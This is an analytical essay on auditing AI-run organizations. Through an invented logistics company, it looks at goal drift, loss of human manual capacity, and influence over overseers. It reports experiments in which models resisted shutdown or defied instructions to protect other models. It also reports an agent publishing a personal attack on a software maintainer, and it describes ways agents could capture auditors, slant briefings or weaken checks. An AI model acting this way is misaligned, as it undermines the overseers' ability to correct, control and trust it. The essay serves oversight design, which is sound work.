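The auditor should then compare this result with the north's own report. If the north reports a cut of 12 points, or 60% of the target, its figure is accurate but includes 3 points that probably had nothing to do with the order. If it reports that it has reached 30%, the report is false, and that should worry the board more than the slow progress.

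Continuing to measure reveals the delay and the persistence:

| Months after the order | North | South | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 0 points |
| 3 | 38% | 47% | 9 points |
| 9 | 44% | 46% | 2 points |

Here the order had no effect in the first month, and by the ninth month only 2 of the 9 points remained. A board that checked only in the third month would have missed both results.

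Displacement can make the response look larger than it was. Suppose the north moved 5 points of its spending to a new "priority" service that also delivers the same day. Its real share is then 43%, and the effect of the order is 4 points, or 20% of the target.

The north could also pass work to the south, which is harder to detect. Suppose both divisions would have fallen to 45% without the order, but the north handed over enough same-day deliveries to lift the south to 47%. The order cut the north's share by 7 points and raised the south's by 2, so the net cut was only 5 points. The comparison still gives 9, because it adds the south's increase to the north's cut instead of subtracting it. A third division that can't take over the north's work would be a better comparison.

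A response of 45% can have innocent causes. If contracts with hauliers meant that the north could change only 12 points within three months, it achieved 9 of a possible 12, or 75%. The gap between the divisions also varies by chance. If it typically changes by about 4 points over three months (one standard deviation), the 95% range for the effect is roughly 1 to 17 points, or 5% to 85% of the target. The order probably had some effect, but the board can't tell how close the north came to ignoring it or fully obeying it. Averaging four independent pairs of divisions would narrow the range to 5 to 13 points, or 25% to 65%.

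### AI agents whose goals change

No one seems to have tested yet whether a whole AI-run organization changes course when told to. The closest experiments test single agents. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's real goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but its instructions told it to maximize profits first and switch to that goal once the fund met a set condition.

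The researchers scored two kinds of drift from 0 to 1: putting the budget into the wrong stocks, and failing to sell the stocks bought in the first phase. They compared each run with one in which the agent had only the real goal. For example, if an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after the switch, its score for the first kind was 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measured drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The agents drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. They most likely drifted because they copied the pattern of their own earlier actions, though Arike and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive.

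*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. Every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of news and emails pushing it toward another goal. But many drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. After the longer version of the goal switch, most of these models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten rounds.

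Both studies suggest that an auditor should check old commitments as well as new ones. The northern division could stop signing same-day contracts but let the existing ones renew for years. If a board replaces its purchasing agent with another company's model, the new agent may inherit the drift by reading all of its predecessor's logs, so it should probably start with only the board's mandate. The risk may depend on the job, since most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room.

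Another of their experiments comes closer to a redirection test. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually succeeded. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. But the researchers sent no message announcing the change, so the agents that kept pursuing profits may not have noticed it. For that reason, a board should announce a new order rather than just edit the old one.

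The experiments give mixed evidence on whether an agent's stated goal reveals drift. In the 2025 study, agents that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often, so asking them their goal would have helped detect the drift. But several of the newer models stated the right goal and still failed to pursue it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so watching individual actions may not help much either. Comparing totals from before and after an order avoids this problem.

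All these agents faced a simple choice between two opposing goals, and the models are now old. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it is too easy.

### Whether models accept being stopped

The most drastic order is to stop altogether. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when it was instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else.

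Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs per condition. The researchers counted only immediate compliance as a pass, so a run failed if the model first tried to save its work.

| What Gemini was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Its next request would shut it down | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to comply | 84% |
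| The same, with shutdown taking priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing its task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. Critics replied that a model without such a drive can still resist shutdown because it would keep the model from finishing its task. They argued that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and that a clearer prompt fixes only one case at a time.

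Thorstad also doubts that the results support fears of catastrophe, since the experiment covered a single harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. But clear instructions haven't always been enough. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes an AI-controlled robot dog that sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

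A board can use these results without settling what motivates the models. The wording of an order strongly affects the response, so a test order should specify which existing goals it overrides. If same-day deliveries in the north don't fall after an order that says only to "reduce" them, the organization may be trying to meet a sales target that nobody withdrew. If they still don't fall after the board explicitly suspends the target, innocent explanations are much less plausible.

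In an organization with many agents, some agents may resist the shutdown of others. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which models defied their instructions in order to keep other models from being shut down. An order to retire the purchasing agent might therefore fail because of the agents that work with it, even if the purchasing agent would comply.

### Recognized tests, small orders and costs

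An organization that recognizes a test may comply only while the test lasts. There is some evidence that models suspect tests, but suspicion doesn't always make them more obedient. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When it was told in advance to comply, it failed less often, but it wondered this in 89% of the failures. Menon and colleagues also saw signs that models suspected a test, and suggest that this may lead models to follow the most recent instruction in order to seem adaptable. A staged test could therefore make an organization look better or worse than it is.

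The best remedy is to test with changes that the principals want anyway. Taylor's appointment was not a test, and the ICC had no reason to treat it as one. If the logistics company's board wants to cut same-day delivery everywhere, it can flip a coin to choose which of the two divisions gets the order first, then give the other the same order three months later. The agents may still guess that the directors watch a new order closely, which is a good reason to measure again after nine months.

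Compliance with small orders is weak evidence of compliance with large ones. Gemini always complied when the shutdown came after its task, but only 7% of the time when the shutdown interrupted the task and it had not been told which took priority. A company might likewise cut same-day delivery by 5 points without trouble and still resist closing the service. The board could test cuts of several sizes. If the response is 90% for a cut of 5 points, 70% for 10 and 45% for 20, there is little reason to expect a cut of 50 points to go smoothly. No small test can establish whether the agents would accept being completely replaced, and carrying out that order would also require people who can take over the work.

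Tests also cost money. If each point of same-day delivery earns the north $10,000 a month, cutting 9 points for three months costs $270,000, which is a lot to pay for information. When the board wants the cut anyway, the only extra cost is what it loses by leaving the south unchanged for three months.

Waterman and Wood note that career officials can wait out politicians who want change. Agents that learn from experience may start to wait out the board if it keeps giving staged orders and withdrawing them three months later.

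## Whether people could still run the organization themselves

A board that orders its agents to stop needs people who can do the work afterwards. Reversibility is the ability of humans to take back an organization's functions without too much expense or disruption. An organization can lose this ability without drifting. The logistics company's agents could buy fuel from two suppliers for ten years, as the board ordered, and by then the company might have no people who know how to buy fuel. Drifted and undrifted companies probably lose reversibility at about the same rate, so its loss is almost no evidence of drift (a likelihood ratio near 1).

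Drift costs less to undo if people can still run the organization themselves. Suppose the agents keep all the fuel orders with one supplier despite repeated instructions, and the directors put the cost of this risk at $20,000 a month. If replacing the agents would cost $600,000 in late deliveries and emergency hiring, the board would need 30 months to recover the money, and it may well decide to live with the problem. If trained staff could take over for $120,000, it would need only six. A high replacement cost also weakens the directors' other powers, whether or not the agents exploit it or even know about it, because a veto means little if the board can't afford to replace agents that ignore it.

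A company can lose the skills, staff, documents or physical means that people would need to run it themselves. Skills are missing if the manager who used to buy fuel still works there but can no longer judge a quote. Staff are missing if she retires and nobody replaces her. The company lacks documents if the suppliers' terms exist only in the agents' memory files, and physical means if only software can open the warehouse doors. A few weeks of practice might restore the manager's skills, but hiring her successor could take months, and neither would let people open the doors without the software.

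### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how operators in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits lose their skills. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people who only watch get no practice, so a skilled operator slowly becomes unskilled. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

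An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't know the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Watching a display all shift doesn't replace this, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of their first operators, who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Operators could keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period each shift or by practicing on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

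### Studies of pilots, doctors and programmers

The evidence for this argument concerns individuals, so it applies to whole organizations only by analogy. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well, even though few had recently practiced flying without these aids. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. When the researchers made an altimeter read wrongly, every pilot noticed a problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters and twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

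All 16 pilots had trained in the older method of navigation, and none still practiced it. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. If the pattern holds for the logistics company, its staff could quickly relearn how to place a fuel order but would find it harder to know which contracts are about to expire or to work out why a price looks wrong.

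A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared the performance of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers before and after they started using AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

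A change in the mix of patients may explain part of this drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers then took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations almost doubled. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The centers with the highest initial rates also saw the largest drops, which can happen by chance when a rate starts unusually high.

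Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the later period, a lower rate than they had before without it. AI usually raises the rate, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful in general.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After they stopped, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before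 they used it.

The studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a board could help staff recover their skills by having them work without AI for a while. But the Norwegian study didn't count smaller growths, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

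People who start out with AI might never learn the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using an unfamiliar software library and let a random half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was in debugging (finding and explaining errors), which people need to do when they check an agent's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

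Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that the assistant caused the lower scores. But none of the participants knew the library beforehand, so the study measures learning, not the loss of an existing skill. They had at most 35 minutes for the two tasks and took the quiz straight afterwards. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that such subgroups are too small to support strong conclusions. The participants also chose how to use the AI, and curious people may learn more whatever tool they use.

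By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations, although the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the effects will most likely be mixed, depending on the task, the person's expertise, and how much of the thinking the AI does. It also warns that institutions will more easily notice experienced staff becoming more productive than beginners failing to learn. At the logistics company, a fuel manager's excellent work could make it easy to miss that her deputy has never negotiated a contract.

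### Whether supervising agents wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An overseer needs to pay attention, know what is going on, and understand the underlying work. Agents take over the tasks that used to exercise these abilities and leave people with a long series of requests to approve, so overseers may get worse at overseeing the more they do it.

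Agents trained on tired people's approvals may learn to write summaries that read easily but leave out the difficult parts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

Their paper is an argument without new data. Some of its evidence comes from people writing essays with chatbots or describing their own experience, and the effect on agents' training is still a hypothesis. But people inside AI companies report something similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

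### Going back to manual work in Ukraine and Norway

Two cyberattacks forced companies to find out whether people could still do the work. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. At one company, 30 substations were offline for three hours.

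The attackers had also erased computers and permanently disabled some of the equipment that linked the substations to the control rooms. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* notes that operators had to go to the substations to do the work. The companies could recover quickly because they still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. In late February 2016, two months after the attack, the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

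In March 2019, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit the Norwegian aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. The company refused to pay and moved many plants to manual operation. Its smelters kept running almost normally, but a unit that makes building products nearly stopped. Most of the other plants that shape aluminum were back to roughly 70% to 80% of normal output within about a week. Restoring all the computer systems took months, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Backups helped, and retired workers reportedly came back to show colleagues the older methods.

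None of these companies was AI-run, and a sudden attack is much easier to notice than drift. They could also call on people who knew how to do the work by hand, such as retired fuel buyers. A company that used agents from its first day would have no former employees with that experience.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many manual skills without losing control. Few people can bake good bread, but customers still influence what bakeries sell because they can shop elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the logistics company doesn't need to buy fuel by hand if it can easily change software vendors. Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize and track.

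The bakery argument is right about most skills, but it depends on customers having a real alternative and being able to recognize a bad product. Switching vendors may change little if every vendor's agents run on the same model. Anyone can taste bad bread, but a director who has never negotiated a fuel contract may not recognize a bad one. And if every delivery company automates its purchasing, there may eventually be no experienced fuel buyers to hire.

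The board can let many skills lapse, as long as somebody can still judge the agents' work, change vendors, and keep urgent deliveries moving. Some functions don't need a manual backup. If the agents' night storage business fails, the company can close it, but it can't stop delivering medicine.

### What a board could measure

A timed manual drill is the most direct test. The board picks a function, disconnects the agents from it for a day, and records how much work the staff complete and how many mistakes they make. Suppose a company normally delivers 10,000 parcels a day, but its staff can plan routes for only 4,000 without the agents. A five-day failure would leave a backlog of 30,000 parcels. If the company could deliver 11,000 a day once the agents returned, it would need another 30 days to catch up.

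A poor first result may only mean that the staff had never tried the procedure. Later results may improve because people have learned the drill, so the board should vary which function it tests and when. Oral examinations can show whether people understand the work, but a person can explain a fuel contract well and still be unable to negotiate one in time.

The board could also count the critical functions that have a qualified person, meaning somebody who has passed a drill in the past year. It should check the other requirements at the same time, as in this invented example:

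| Function | Qualified people | Records readable without AI | Physical means | Could run by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying fuel | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing hauliers | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning routes | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Running the warehouse | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Paying bills | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the five functions have a qualified person, but the company could run only two of them by hand. If the same manager is the qualified person for both fuel and hauliers, she may be able to run only one at a time.

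To test the records, an auditor could pick 20 contracts at random and ask a manager to find the price, end date and exit fee of each within an hour, without AI. The manager could fail even if the company has kept every document, because the contracts may be buried in a million pages of agents' messages. People would then struggle to find them quickly in an emergency.

The time and cost of changing AI suppliers matter even if the staff are excellent. Suppose the exit fee is $200,000, moving the data costs $100,000, and the company pays a second supplier $25,000 a week for six weeks while it checks the new agents. The total is $450,000. Such estimates are often too low, so the board should try running one division on another supplier's agents for a few weeks. The new agents should start from the board's mandate, not from the old agents' logs.

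All these measures cost money, and a board may reasonably accept a slow recovery in exchange for cheaper deliveries. It should make that choice openly and write the minimum manual capacity it will accept into the mandate, such as two qualified people for every critical function. If the agents then cancel the drills to save money, or leave the fuel manager's job vacant for a year, they have disobeyed a written order, and the loss of manual capacity is also evidence of drift.

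## Influence of the organization over those who oversee it

The board can write a minimum number of trained staff into its mandate, but someone independent of the agents has to enforce it. An organization can weaken that independence by influencing who its overseers are, what they know, what they want, or what they have the resources to do.

The logistics company's agents could gain influence over their overseers through at least five channels. They control information if they write the board's only briefing on fuel and leave out the smaller supplier's lower quote. They use persuasion if they include both quotes but tailor their case for the single-supplier contract to each director's worries. They influence appointments if they draw up the shortlist for a vacant board seat and omit everyone who has ever bought fuel. They use money if they pay the audit firm three times as much for consulting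 as for the audit. They create dependence if the county that licenses the company comes to rely on it to deliver medicine, because the county would then find it hard to suspend the license.

All of this could happen in a well-run company. Every briefing leaves something out, many audit firms sell advice, and a county may choose the company because it delivers on time. The agents are also entitled to argue openly for a single supplier, and it isn't drift if the directors hear both sides and vote for the change.

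### The test for regulatory capture

Scholars of regulation have had to separate ordinary lobbying from regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
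2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that an industry benefited from a rule, or had a motive to influence its regulator, isn't enough to establish capture. An industry can benefit by coincidence, by mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected.

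For a company, the board's dated mandate can replace the public interest as the standard for judging oversight. Suppose an auditor criticizes the loss of the second fuel supplier in her spring report but doesn't mention it in her autumn report. If the board's order to keep two suppliers is still in force, her oversight has moved away from the mandate. The company's AI agents may have caused the change if they doubled her firm's consulting contract a week after the spring report. If they instead told her truthfully that a second supplier was about to sign, they only gave her information.

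Intent is the hardest part to judge when software makes the decision. If AI agents expand an auditor's consulting contract after she criticizes the organization, one substitute for judging intent is to rerun their decision with her criticism deleted from their inputs. If they still expand the contract, they probably wanted the consulting. If they don't, the criticism helped cause the offer, and the board should find out whether the agents wanted her to help fix the problem or to keep quiet about it.

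Carpenter and Moss set their standard high because they think people allege capture far too easily, and they accept that the standard will miss some real cases. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that groups that lose a policy fight are more likely to call the process captured. A director who has just lost a vote might likewise claim that the agents have captured the process.

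A board doesn't need this much proof to take precautions, though. It can move the consulting work to another firm without accusing anyone, and the change would be worthwhile even if the agents had no intent to influence the board.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. An auditor who has become lenient about fuel contracts but would still notice missing cash is worth keeping until the board can find a better one. Carpenter and Moss also discuss cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry, perhaps without realizing it. Directors who read only the agents' reports could start to see rural customers as "low-density demand" and forget why they ordered the company to serve those customers.

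### What happened with human auditors and regulators

Enron had influence over its auditor, Arthur Andersen, through both money and appointments. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The next year, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off the account. Bass was an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's practices. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered much more to the Houston office and the partner in charge, so an auditor's dependence on a client can be invisible in the firm's overall accounts.

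Larger studies of fees give mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of earnings management at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that part of this result depended on the measures used. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might not survive.

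Long relationships between auditors and their clients don't look clearly harmful. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it was more likely after many years. A new auditor is more independent but knows less about the company.

Companies choose their auditors, so these comparisons can't cleanly separate the effect of the money from the effect of the kind of company that spends it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had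 others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less. This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report, but the reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Money can also influence regulators through politicians. In the United States, state commissions set electric utilities' profits. Van Orden's *Power Play* compared 30 states that let utilities donate to political campaigns with 20 that didn't, and concluded that looser limits on donations can lead to regulatory capture. Higher profits alone wouldn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because one would also need to know what profit the public interest justified.

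Regulators' later jobs also often raise suspicion. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who left for private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skills, though the researchers couldn't rule out favoritism in some groups. A later job is therefore weak evidence without a review of the regulator's earlier decisions. AI agents can't take a later job at a director's company, but they could offer a job to a director's relative.

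An overseer may also go easy on an organization to avoid trouble. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, which holds that officials who worry about their careers may distort decisions to avoid public criticism. An AI agent has already tried to exploit this kind of worry. According to Anthropic (2026), after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The maintainer was not the agent's overseer, but an agent could do the same to an auditor.

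### Experiments with AI advisers

The most relevant experiment, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests whether experts follow an AI agent's preferences. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) each worked with Anthropic's coding agent to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the program.

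The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two methods to use for comparing farms, whether to cover all members or only enrolled farms, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. A coin flip secretly decided which option each person's agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

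Given two options, the specialists chose the agent's 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure as a reason to doubt human sign-off on major decisions, but it covers only the four analytical choices. A separate coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favored, and this shifted people's recommendations by only 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the agent's leanings on the analytical choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory,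 but it suggests that an agent can influence a decision more through the calculations behind it than by arguing for a conclusion.

The same could easily happen with the logistics company's rural routes. The routes might lose $1 a parcel if the agents divide warehouse rent by the number of parcels, and earn 50 cents a parcel if they divide it by the space each parcel takes up. Both methods are defensible. The board would see one figure and debate whether to keep the routes, without knowing that the agents' choice of method had determined whether they showed a profit or a loss.

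Directors are in some ways in a weaker position than the specialists, because they read the finished briefing instead of questioning the agent as it works, and they usually know less about the methods. But directors can discuss the briefing with each other, know their own mandate, and have more at stake than people doing a one-hour exercise. The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also gave the agents their preferences, so the trial shows that people follow an agent's preferences, but not that agents usually push any.

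A board that banned AI briefings might get advice that was more independent but also more often wrong. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

Persuasion studies are much larger but resemble a boardroom less. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) presents research from the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants, in which the most advanced models raised persuasion by 12 to 16 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These participants gave opinions on national politics after a short conversation, whereas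 a director may read the same agents' briefings every month for years, and her vote has direct consequences.

Changing what people say is also easier than changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants chose how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This is reassuring, but people can decide how generous to be without learning new facts, whereas a director who has never bought fuel has to rely on the briefing to judge a fuel purchase.

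An agent could also influence directors by agreeing with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, found that the AI was 29 points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's initial leaning. If the agents know that a director likes a single-supplier contract, they may give her more reasons to like it. Directors could write down their views before reading a briefing and hide those notes from the agents.

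### Why the other signs can go quiet

Directors who have merely stopped reading reports can start again when an auditor warns them. If the agents also influence the auditor, the directors may never get that warning.

Suppose the company has drifted, and each of five independent checks has a 50% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one does is 97% (1 − 0.5^5). But if all the results go to one audit partner, and there is an 80% chance that she passes none of them on, the board's chance of hearing about the drift falls to about 19% (0.97 × 0.2). A sixth check would raise that by less than one percentage point.

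The agents could also weaken the checks themselves. If they schedule the auditor's work, they may learn when she intends to plant flawed proposals. If they draft the board's standing orders, they could leave the two-supplier rule out of the next version. A lack of alarms is weak evidence that all is well if the organization influences the people who would raise them. At least one check should therefore go straight to somebody the agents don't deal with, such as an auditor whom the shareholders hire and pay directly.

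### Measuring influence over overseers

The most direct way to measure this influence is to give overseers independent information on some proposals and compare their decisions. Suppose the board hires an analyst who works only for the directors. An auditor randomly assigns 200 proposals so that the directors get the agents' briefing for half and the analyst's for the other half. They approve 90 of the 100 proposals with the agents' briefing and 60 of the 100 with the analyst's. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41.

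This shows that the source of the briefing affects the directors' decisions, but not which source is better. The analyst may have missed facts that the agents knew, so the auditor should examine the 40 proposals that the directors rejected after reading the analyst's briefing. If most of them broke a standing order, the agents' briefings have probably been hiding such problems. If most were sensible, the board needs a better analyst.

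The board should also log who drafted each oversight document, including agendas, minutes, audit plans and the questions directors ask the agents. Suppose agents drafted 2 of 12 such documents in January and 10 of 12 in December. The directors may only have wanted to save time, since human staff draft papers for boards too. The increase is more worrying if the directors used to rewrite the drafts and now sign them unchanged, or if topics that a director raised keep disappearing from the agenda.

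Rotating overseers can reveal influence that the organization has slowly gained over them. Because new auditors miss things, the outgoing and incoming auditors should separately examine the same 50 contracts before the handover. If the new auditor objects to 12 and the old one to 3, the board can review the contracts on which they disagree. If the auditors rely on AI, the new one should use a model from a different company, or the rotation may change little.

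Somebody outside the organization should track everything it gives to the people and bodies that oversee it, including consulting fees, donations, discounts, free software and jobs. Suppose a company pays its audit firm $200,000 a year for the audit and $600,000 for other work. If the firm's total revenue is $40 million, the company provides only 2% of it. But if the partner who signs the audit brings in $1.6 million a year, the company provides half of that, and she has much more to lose than her firm does. Payments may grow because the company has grown, so it helps to compare them with its sales and to check whether they jump after a critical report.

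## What outsiders can see in filings, purchases and physical footprint

A consulting contract can make an auditor lenient, but it gives the company no hold over a rival, creditor or journalist who has never dealt with it. These outsiders can't read the agents' logs, so they have to rely on the traces an organization leaves in public. A trace can show that something has changed, but rarely whether the principals wanted the change, because the mandate is usually private. The logistics company might leave traces like these:

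| Public trace | Possible drift | Ordinary growth | Inside measure it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registers and accounts | A subsidiary the board never discussed | A subsidiary for a new region | Spending against the approved budget |
| Lenders' notices of secured loans | A loan without a board vote | A loan the board approved | Decisions reserved for humans |
| Procurement and property records | Leases far from any delivery route | Leases near new customers | Unexplained expansion |
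| Power and building permits | Far more electricity than parcel sorting needs | Power use that rises with deliveries | Computing hours |
| Satellite images | Trucks at an unreported site | More trucks at known sites | Physical counts |
| Job advertisements | No search for a new fuel manager | Many openings for warehouse staff | People who could run each function |
| Court cases | Many hauliers with the same complaint | Disputes that rise with deliveries | Accuracy of the agents' reports |
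| Public code | Changes that no human reviewed | More code and more reviewers | Override rate and staff understanding |
| Public payment ledgers | Regular payments to an unknown account | Larger payments to known suppliers | Cash and supplier confirmations |

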